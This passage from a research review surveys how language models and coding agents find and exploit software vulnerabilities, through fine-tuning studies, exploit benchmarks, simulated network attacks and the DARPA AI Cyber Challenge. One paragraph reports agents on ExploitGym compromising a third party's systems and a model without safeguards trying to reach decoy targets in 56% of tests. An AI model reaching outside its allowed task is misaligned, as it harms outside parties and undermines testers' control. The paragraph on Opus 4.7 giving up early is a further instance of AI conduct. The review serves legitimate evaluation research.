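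At least part of the gain may have come from the model learning to predict bugs more often, because every trace in the best training set ends in a bug. Without reasoning, the trained model found 7.3 percentage points more of the violations but cleared 10.7 points fewer of the safe programs. Its average accuracy over the two groups fell from about 70.1% to 68.4%, so it reported bugs more often without getting better at telling safe programs from unsafe ones.

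The explanation no longer fits when the model uses reasoning. Accuracy on safe programs was lower because about 14% of the answers for those programs were unfinished. The trained model called about 8% of the safe programs unsafe, compared with about 9% for the original model. Among answers that reached a verdict, accuracy on safe programs was 90.8%, against 91.2% before training, while detection of violations rose from 50.8% to 77.1%.

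These figures exclude the unfinished answers, many of them on longer programs, where the model might also have made more mistakes. Tripling the length limit raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points. An unfinished answer uses computing time and leaves the program unchecked, but it doesn't give a maintainer a false alarm to investigate. Training therefore made this model better at finding violations when it could reason, and probably no worse at recognizing safe code, but it also left more programs without an answer.

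The layout of the traces also mattered, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from their meaning alone. Soteria writes its logs as web pages, with tags that mark the level of each entry. When Bayer and colleagues removed the tags and trained on the remaining text, detection without reasoning was only three points lower. Detection with reasoning fell to 33.2%, and 45% of the answers gave no verdict. Summaries of the traces in ordinary English did even worse. The researchers suspect that the nested tags supported the model's reasoning, but they didn't test this. They also put two example traces into the prompt of the untrained model, and its detection fell to 41.1%.

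Memory safety is the most relevant property for security. Detection of memory-safety violations rose from 19.0% to 47.0%, which still leaves more than half of them unfound. Detection of programs that never stop rose from 78.5% to 94.5%. Soteria doesn't check for this, so the gain suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of bug types. The gains on data races and unreachable errors were too small to be statistically reliable. Training helped most on longer programs, with detection rising from 30.4% to 57.1% on those of 101 to 200 lines.

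Reasoning helped a larger model more than training helped the small one. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters and was not given traces, rose from 56.9% to 77.8% with reasoning and still correctly identified 95.2% of the safe programs. It is unknown whether traces would improve a model of that size or the much stronger ones now in use. Bayer and colleagues trained one model with one engine on one language, and they didn't test it on real vulnerabilities.

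### Fine-tuning on real vulnerabilities

Most specialized detectors learn from examples of vulnerable and safe functions, with no record of what the code does when it runs. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined what models learn from such examples. They merged three public collections of C and C++ code and built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One dataset adds patched versions of these functions, and the other an equal number of unrelated functions. A model that does well at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, but badly at telling them from their patched versions, has probably learned what sort of code tends to be vulnerable rather than what makes it vulnerable.

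The researchers fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset. In one version of the training, the models learned only to give a verdict. In the other, they learned to write an explanation first. GPT-5.4 supplied the model explanations, and it knew the correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's note on the change. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

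| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in test | Explains first | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | No | 84.4 | 22.8 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Yes | 61.2 | 26.7 |
| Unrelated | Patched | No | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Unrelated | Patched | Yes | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| Patched | Patched | No | 72.4 | 62.5 |
| Patched | Patched | Yes | 49.3 | 43.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated functions, the model reported 94.4% of patched code as vulnerable, although it had seemed to detect vulnerabilities fairly well on other code. The other four models reported 94% to 95% of patched code as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues call this the semantic trap, in which fine-tuning raises a model's score by teaching it to recognize functions that resemble vulnerable ones.

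The 94% may exaggerate the problem. The same Qwen model found 84.4% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97.5% in the other. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so the two tests must have used different selections of them. If the researchers split each dataset into training and test parts separately, many functions in the second test would also have been in the training data, and the model may have been responding to near copies of code it had memorized. The researchers kept each vulnerable function with its partner but don't describe a common split for the two datasets.

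Learning to explain first reduced false reports on patched code from 94.4% to 59.7%, but it also reduced recall from 97.5% to 63.4%. The gap between the two rates, which would be zero for a detector that can't tell vulnerable code from patched code, went from 3.1 points to 3.7. Across the five models, the gap was between 1.7 and 3.4 points without explanations and between 3.3 and 5.9 with them. Explanations therefore mostly made the models report fewer vulnerabilities, whether or not the code was patched. When training used patched functions, the gap was wider, about 10 points for Qwen3-8B, and adding explanations narrowed it for four of the five models.

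In tests against unrelated functions, explanations made detection worse. Recall fell for all five models, and the false-positive rate also rose for three of them.

Explanations did make the models steadier. When Huang and colleagues applied seven meaning-preserving changes to the test functions, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models that gave only verdicts, but by at most about 1.1 points for models that explained first. Verdict-only models also did slightly better when a patch had changed more of the text. The F1 of Qwen3-8B, for example, was 50.4 on nearly identical pairs and 63.1 on the least similar ones. However, the correlations were tiny, all below 0.1, and the researchers point out that nearly identical pairs are harder for anybody. They found no such pattern in models that explained first, but they warn that those models' scores may already have been too low to fall much further.

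The quality of the explanations may be the real obstacle. Huang and colleagues chose their three collections partly because an earlier check had found more than 50% of the labels accurate, which is a low bar. When a label was wrong, GPT-5.4 still had to write a convincing description of a flaw that didn't exist or explain why vulnerable code was safe. A model trained on such accounts learns to produce arguments for a given verdict. Soteria's traces of manifest bugs, by contrast, record errors that the engine has proved. This difference may explain why reasoning helped much more in one experiment than in the other, though the two also differ in their programs, training methods and questions.

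Huang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, to sort the faulty explanations. False alarms came disproportionately from mistakes about the order in which code runs and about library functions. Missed flaws more often involved simultaneous access to data or confusion over what counts as a vulnerability. The researchers present these categories as descriptions of the written explanations, not of what happens inside the models. They tested only small models and doubt that size alone would solve the problem, but Bayer and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B are a reason to keep that question open.

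### Giving a model the results of program analysis

Besides training, another way to add knowledge is to have a program analyze the code and give its findings to the model along with the question. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) does this with a code property graph, which combines a program's structure, the order in which its statements can run and the flow of data between them. One language model writes queries that search the graph for possible flaws. The results identify a slice of the program, which contains the statements relevant to the suspected flaw, even when they are in different functions. A second model then judges whether the slice is vulnerable.

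The slices were 68% to 91% shorter than the original code, and the system's F1 was 15% to 40% higher than that of earlier detectors. This improvement doesn't isolate the value of knowing how the program behaves, because the researchers also fine-tuned their models, and a slice both removes distracting code and adds context from other functions. Either could explain much of the gain.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) isolated the effect of their program analysis by keeping the model and code the same and changing only the notes supplied with the code. Their analyzer reads a C or C++ function and lists each risky operation, such as an array access or a division. For each operation, it states which checks protect it on every path and what the function leaves unchecked. The study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations and 16,572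 verdicts.

Accurate notes barely helped the two configurations in the full comparison. Showing all the notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, well within the margin of error. Showing only the notes about operations that the patch had touched raised it by four to six points, but that gain was not statistically reliable either, and in practice nobody knows in advance which notes those are.

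A preliminary experiment suggests a likely reason, which is that the notes repeated what the model could already identify in the code. Liu and Gao had the model DeepSeek-chat predict the output of short Python programs and checked 1,257 claims it made along the way. None of the 337 claims about the programs' structure was wrong. When the same model examined 30 pairs of C functions, its statements about individual lines were also nearly always correct. Its mistakes were omissions and poor judgments about what mattered. These results agree with the cases in which Bayer and colleagues saw models describe a bug correctly and then dismiss it. They fit less well with the findings of Lu and colleagues, whose models often misread code when explaining longer, real functions.

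The analyzer also looked only inside the function. All 151 real vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues examined depended on something outside the vulnerable function, so these notes couldn't supply the information that a model most often lacks. The experiment is good evidence that restating what a capable model can read for itself doesn't help, but weak evidence about analysis that follows data from one function to another, as *LLMxCPG* does.

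Notes can also be wrong, because analysis tools make mistakes. Liu and Gao tested the effect by comparing invented false notes with true notes about the same operations. When a note wrongly stated that a check was present, DeepSeek-chat found 64% of the vulnerable functions instead of 75%. Four of seven further models lost 13 to 19 points. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing from a patched function, accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the eleven configurations, and DeepSeek-chat's rose from 67% to 79%.

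The written answers suggest why. After a false alarm, DeepSeek-chat usually went to the line in question, found the check and rejected the note. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, which it tended to repeat as fact before moving on. When the researchers asked it only to verify the notes, however, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Qwen-plus, by contrast, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6 reported nearly everything as vulnerable regardless of the notes.

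Correct analysis results improved detection very slightly, but results that wrongly indicated code was safe made detection clearly worse for several models. This decline is a risk for any system in which an analyzer marks code as safe before a model reviews it.

Warning the model in the prompt did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as unverified claims raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on a new set the gain was only seven points and not statistically significant. Adding a separate step worked better: the model checked each note against the code and was then shown which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without making true notes less useful. For Qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. The test was fixed in advance,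 which makes the DeepSeek-chat result more convincing than most prompt comparisons.

The order of the steps may also matter. When DeepSeek-chat gave a verdict before seeing any notes and then reconsidered, accurate notes raised its accuracy by five points. Liu and Gao tested this only on the data they used to develop their methods, so it needs to be repeated on new data.

### Written procedures for coding agents

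A coding agent can look up callers and trace data through a project itself, but it may lack a good procedure. Developers now share thousands of files of written instructions, called skills, that tell agents how to carry out a task. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 skills on 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that became public in June 2026. The agent was Claude Code, running with four different models. It had the complete source code from before each vulnerability was fixed and was told which files to inspect, which narrowed the search considerably in a project of that size.

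A run succeeded only if the agent named the right function, statement and type of weakness. Of 14,800 runs, 24.4% found the function and 11.1% got all three right. The success rate ranged from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro across models, and from 3% to 15.75% across skills. The better skills tended to have the agent gather many candidates and then verify each one, while the weaker ones often started from a fixed list of suspicious operations.

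The type of flaw mattered even more. Agents fully identified 39.5% of the writes outside a block of memory, where the evidence (a length, a copy and the size of the destination) is often close together, as in `greet`. For most flaws that depend on the order of events, such as errors in locking, the rate was below 5%. To find these, an agent has to work out how separate parts of the running kernel interact. In one failed run, the agent found an operation and the code that frees a block of memory when that operation times out, but didn't realize that the hardware could still be using the block.

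Xue and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, analyze the failures and rewrite the five best skills in up to ten rounds. On 100 new vulnerabilities, the share of fully correct runs rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. With Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 8.6% to 18.4%, but with Haiku 4.5 only from 3.4% to 4.4%. Of the 20 combinations of skill and model, 15 improved and three got worse. Because the original and rewritten skills were tested on the same new vulnerabilities, the results are fair evidence that better instructions help agents find more of the known flaws.

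The study reports no runs without a skill, so its results don't show whether instructions are better than none. The original skills may have helped, made no difference or made the agents less successful. The study also doesn't report how many false positives the agents produced. The rewritten skills may have raised the success rate partly by making agents examine more code and report more candidates. Maintainers would then have to spend more time checking reports, which the scores don't measure.

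Xue and colleagues also had a language model assign each failure a main cause, and people who checked a sample agreed with it about 80% of the time. Gaps in the instructions were the main cause of roughly 40% of failures in the first experiment, but of almost none when the agent used the rewritten skills on new cases. Nearly 89% of the runs with the rewritten skills still fell short of a fully correct answer, often because the agent had the relevant code available but never properly examined it.

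## Benchmarks in which agents must prove a flaw by running code

In most tests of detection, researchers compare a model's verdict with a label. In runnable benchmarks, a coding agent gets a whole project and has to produce an input that makes the program fail, or an exploit that takes control of it. In 2025, the best agents could reproduce about a fifth of the known flaws in CyberGym, a large benchmark of this kind. A year later, the leading models scored close to its maximum. These scores are good evidence of agents' abilities but weaker evidence of their methods, because an agent that can run a program can also succeed by trial and error.

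### How a runnable test works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a project's source code from just before its developers fixed a vulnerability, a short description of the flaw, and a copy of the program built with sanitizers. The agent writes and submits an input, sees how the program responds, and can change the input and try again. An input counts only if it sets off a sanitizer in the old version and not in the patched one. An input that crashes both versions fails, because either it triggered a different flaw or the patch is incomplete.

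The two conditions prevent an agent from passing by luck, because a random file will almost never get through a program's input checks and reach one particular flaw. The agent can also read a function's callers, which tests on isolated functions left out.

Success doesn't prove that the agent understood the flaw. All the vulnerabilities in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already triggered each one without interpreting the code. Agents sometimes work in a similar way. In one run, GPT-4.1 found the relevant function and a sample file, altered the file, saw no crash, then altered it again and caused one.

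Blind search can't explain most successes. Agents had at most 100 steps per task, whereas Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing tools to find a flaw in an OSS-Fuzz project. An agent that succeeds within 100 steps must have used the code or the description to narrow the search. It could have done so by working out how the program behaves, or partly by matching words in the description to names in the code, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

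Chance also affects which tasks an agent solves. Four agent programs using the same model, GPT-4.1, had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. If success depended only on whether the model could understand a flaw, the four should have solved mostly the same tasks.

### CyberGym

The benchmark contains 1,507 vulnerabilities, made public between 2017 and April 2025, from 188 C and C++ projects. Most are memory errors, because sanitizers can detect those reliably, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle logic errors such as a missing permission check. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median description has 24 words. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

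In the first round of tests, where most models ran without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate, at 17.9%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. Agents did best when a very short input could trigger the flaw. In about two thirds of the tasks, the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only about 10% of these.

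GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% with only the code. The main CyberGym score therefore measures skill at proving known flaws more than at detecting unknown ones. Memorization doesn't seem to have affected the early scores much. For four models, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between flaws that became public before the end of the model's training data and those that became public after it, though the later groups contained only 88 to 142 flaws.

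By June 2026, CyberGym could barely separate the leading models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives a score of 74% for Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the benchmark as essentially saturated by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released in April 2026 to selected organizations only. About 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make it clear that the agent must trigger that specific flaw. Anthropic reports that leading models succeed more than 95% of the time when any crash counts. Differences among the top scores may therefore depend more on how a model interprets the instructions than on its skill.

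Shi and colleagues built CyberGym-E2E partly to cover more stages of the work. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to test whether an agent can find a flaw, prove it exists and then patch it.

### From a crash to a working exploit

In ExploitGym, the agent starts with a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, which is where CyberGym ends, and must turn them into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove that the exploit works, the agent must retrieve a secret that it could not reach legitimately. Wang and colleagues collected 898 tasks: 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the Linux kernel. A second agent reads the record of each successful attempt and rejects the attempt if the exploit relied on a different flaw.

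These results are from May 2026. The first two columns count successes within two hours with the software's standard defenses turned off. For the last column, the researchers turned the defenses on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Secret retrieved by any flaw | By the intended flaw | Still solved with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
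| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The difference between the first two columns partly reflects agents discovering flaws other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 used another flaw in 90 of its 210 successful attacks. Agents that did this had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one, though in some cases they may have already known about old flaws in that version.

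The judging is probably sound. Human experts checked 58 attempts, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their verdicts on all 58, while one based on Claude matched them on 56. My one reservation is that the Claude judge, which twice wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw, was the only judge for the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. In the records, it often gave up early after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. It may sometimes have been right, since the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they think only 60% to 70% of the tasks are possible, even with defenses off.

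One of the V8 tasks gives better evidence of understanding than a success rate. The supplied input crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. GPT-5.4 worked out the more general condition behind the flaw, wrote new inputs that met it and eventually ran its own code. Random changes to the original input would be very unlikely to achieve this. The exploit stopped working when the researchers turned the defenses back on.

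*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) also measures partial progress. It uses 41 known V8 flaws, leaves the standard defenses on and gives the agent the patch for each flaw. The agent has 300 turns to demonstrate up to 16 capabilities. These progress from running the patched function to crashing only the vulnerable version, controlling memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier that confines the damage from such flaws), controlling memory outside it, and finally running any code the attacker chooses. Ordinary programs check each capability and vary the contents of memory between rounds so that an agent can't pass with a memorized answer.

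The eight public models nearly always reached the flawed code and often crashed it. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, count 21 in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* by including runs in which the test software prompted the model to continue or to finish up.

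The public models made some progress on certain flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages. They rarely even produced a crash on flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates code while a page is running. Lee and Brumley point out that the compiler flaws require reasoning about what successive stages of the compiler do to a program and when. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. A better grasp of program behavior could explain this, but Mythos Preview differs from the public models in many other ways.

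Both benchmarks have newer scores. According to Alex Goryachev, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, compared with 78.5% for the company's previous model. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's older flaws in training, so it assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on these newer flaws and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

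Familiarity with the old flaws may explain some of the drop from 100% to 39.0%, but the two sets also differ in other ways. ExploitBench consists of flaws that people had exploited or strongly suspected were exploitable, while OpenAI describes its new set only as high-severity. The scoring may differ too, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while for the new set OpenAI reports how often Astra ran arbitrary code.

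An agent with tools can also look for the answer outside the task. Agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later recreated the situation with the hardest tasks and decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Testers therefore need to check how an agent got its score as well as whether the secret it submitted was correct.

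### Simulated networks

Attacking a whole network is a less direct test of finding flaws in code, because the attacker has to move between machines, and stolen passwords or careless settings can help with that as much as software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests agents on such attacks in simulated networks. In one network, called The Last Ones, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

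Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results for Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. The accompanying abstract, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network's design had gone through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of 12, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra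 Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the remaining attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favored the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

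Twelve successes out of twelve can't be luck, and because nobody planted a route, the models can't have succeeded by recognizing a prepared puzzle. If the same setup error was present when GPT-5.6 Sol ran, the head start wasn't enough by itself either. The result is strong evidence of skill at attacking networks, but it doesn't show how much of that skill was reading code.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an external evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, says that in its own expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The two evaluations probably used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

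### How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on the UK institute's expert-level tasks, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI attributes the similar results to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, and to several of the benchmarks being too close to saturation to show a gap. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were far enough from saturation to show one.

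The lead was probably real, though its size is uncertain. Much of it comes from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK institute's networks, and SCONE-bench, which is Anthropic's test of exploiting smart contracts (programs that manage money on a blockchain). The SCONE-bench comparison may not be fair. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%, based on Anthropic's remark that the model exploited everything tested. But Cheng and colleagues made that remark about an updated test with only 12 exploits.

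Epoch AI found no clear answer for discovering flaws. No public benchmark of finding vulnerabilities in source code still had room for higher scores, and the sharp rise in reported vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview's release could reflect a sudden increase in what companies spent on the search. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. This is plausible because a model that can write an exploit can check its own reports.

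Two other results suggest that discovery has also improved. In a private Anthropic benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, where the model must find a flaw before it can trigger it, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, which sells AI security testing, covers public models' attempts to find one critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data. None could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and another run in September cost about $4. Higher spending can't explain this improvement, though one flaw chosen by a vendor is a very small sample.

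### Whether security skill follows from general skill

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. The UK institute has taken a similar view, according to gentic.news. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. If one company's special training had produced the skills, other companies' models would be less likely to acquire them at about the same time. But several companies could have trained their models on security tasks in the same months.

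The evidence is strongest for reasoning, because CyberGym varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same. More reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's success rate, although three other models gained only modestly. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, more reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.2 classify isolated functions. One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can check its reasoning by running the program, which a model that only gives a verdict can't do.

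Autonomy and persistence also raise an agent's score, whether or not it understands programs any better. OpenAI's o4-mini did badly on CyberGym partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

Skill at ordinary coding is a less reliable guide to skill at security. Wang and colleagues tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned for SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairing reported bugs in open-source projects. The models did well on SWE-bench but solved no more than 2% of CyberGym. This is evidence that not every gain in coding carries over to security. It is much weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim about broad gains in large models, because these models were fairly small and narrowly trained. The largest models'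 rankings in coding and security don't match closely either. GPT-6 Astra has its biggest lead over competitors in security, but noze ranks it only third on an index of coding agents.

Over a longer period, the two kinds of score have risen together. The UK institute cites an estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and Epoch AI's security index climbed over much the same time. Any two abilities that improve every few months will be strongly correlated, even if neither causes the other. It would be more informative to know whether Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend in general coding, but the security index can't show this.

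Even a perfect correlation between coding and security scores would not show whether models find vulnerabilities because they understand program semantics. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, training data, tool use, persistence and how readily they refuse a task, and their training data may include more about past vulnerabilities. Lee and Brumley removed one of these differences by running every model with the same software, and found that neither coaching nor a company's own agent software explained the main gap in ability, but the other differences remained. To isolate the effect of semantics, a study would have to change what a model knows about program behavior and keep everything else the same. Bayer and colleagues did this with short C programs, but none of these benchmarks makes that comparison.

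## Competitions in finding and fixing vulnerabilities

A competition gives every entrant the same programs, time limit and scoring rules, and the organizers can plant flaws that no model has seen before. The largest so far was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven autonomous systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws planted in real open-source projects and patched 43 of them. Language models helped the systems find flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, but the ranking depended more on which systems kept running. In contests against people, AI systems have usually beaten most human entrants but not the best.

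### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

Teams had to build systems that could find, prove and repair vulnerabilities in C and Java projects without human help. Zhang and colleagues studied the final using the organizers' database, the code of all seven systems and discussions with the teams. They report that the organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, taking ideas from past vulnerabilities, so that models could not recall the answers from training.

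DARPA (2024) reports that nearly 40 systems competed in the August 2024 semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, working on five projects that included the Linux kernel and the database program SQLite. Together they found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 and found one real bug in SQLite. Carney, the program's manager, puts the total number of planted flaws at 59 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Seven teams advanced, and each won $2 million.

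The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Of the 53 tasks, 48 counted toward the score. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in 16 of these tasks, and six hours to examine a recent change to the code in the other 32. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to trigger it through one of the organizers' harnesses, which are small programs that feed an input to one part of a project.

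Patches earned the most points, and the value of a proof or patch fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Systems also judged 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false. They could earn up to seven more points by linking a proof, a patch and a report on the same flaw, but a wrong link subtracted those points instead. The organizers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams.

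Wrong submissions also reduced a system's score. The organizers multiplied its points for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions on that task that were correct. A system lost 0.01% of its points if it was right 90% of the time, about 6% if it was right half the time, and 13% if it was right 40% of the time.

### What the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally counted 70 planted flaws in the final. DARPA later corrected this to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. Earlier reports, such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, still have the lower percentages. DARPA's page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68%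 of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found.

These totals combine the work of seven systems, and no single system came close to them on both patches and proofs. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup* reports that the second-place system found 28 vulnerabilities. Even if the organizers had planted all 28, that would be less than half of the 63 they planted.

The systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final. Better systems surely account for part of the rise, but the projects, budgets and available models had changed too. The organizers had also made many of the C flaws in the final easy for a fuzzer to find so they could use them to test patching.

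The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without a proof, and none of the C flaws. The Java flaws may have been easier to repair. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws, 12 of them patched. Most of the Java ones make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash a service but doesn't normally give an attacker control of it. The numbers are too small for a general conclusion about the two languages, and DARPA reports similar success rates in C and Java for the planted flaws.

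DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney defines this as the cost of each successful proof, patch, assessment or link, so it is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which implies roughly 2,360 successes. But if all seven systems had proved, patched and linked every planted flaw and judged every report correctly, they would have had only about 1,400. The average therefore probably includes repeated proofs of the same flaw. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 of these for a single flaw before it crashed. Dividing total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, which overstates what one team would need to spend because seven teams did the same work separately.

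### Reliability decided the ranking

These are the results for the seven finalists. Assessments and links account for the rest of each total.

| Team | Total points | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Correct submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 44% | $31,800 |
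| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 43% | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this lead to reliability. The organizers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. 42-b3yond-6ug earned almost as many points for proofs as the winner, but lost most of the points it could have earned for patches because of a bug in its software for submitting them.

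Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Trail of Bits took second place by 8.7 points.

Taesoo Kim, one of the researchers behind this analysis, worked on Team Atlanta's winning system, which is a reason for some caution. However, the finding that rivals' breakdowns produced much of the winning margin is not favorable to Team Atlanta.

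To see how far basic tools could get, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours on the harnesses that could reach each planted flaw. In three attempts, it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C and four of the 23 in Java). They also gave a proof of each flaw to two simple patching agents, which together repaired 36. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied these basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

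### What the models added

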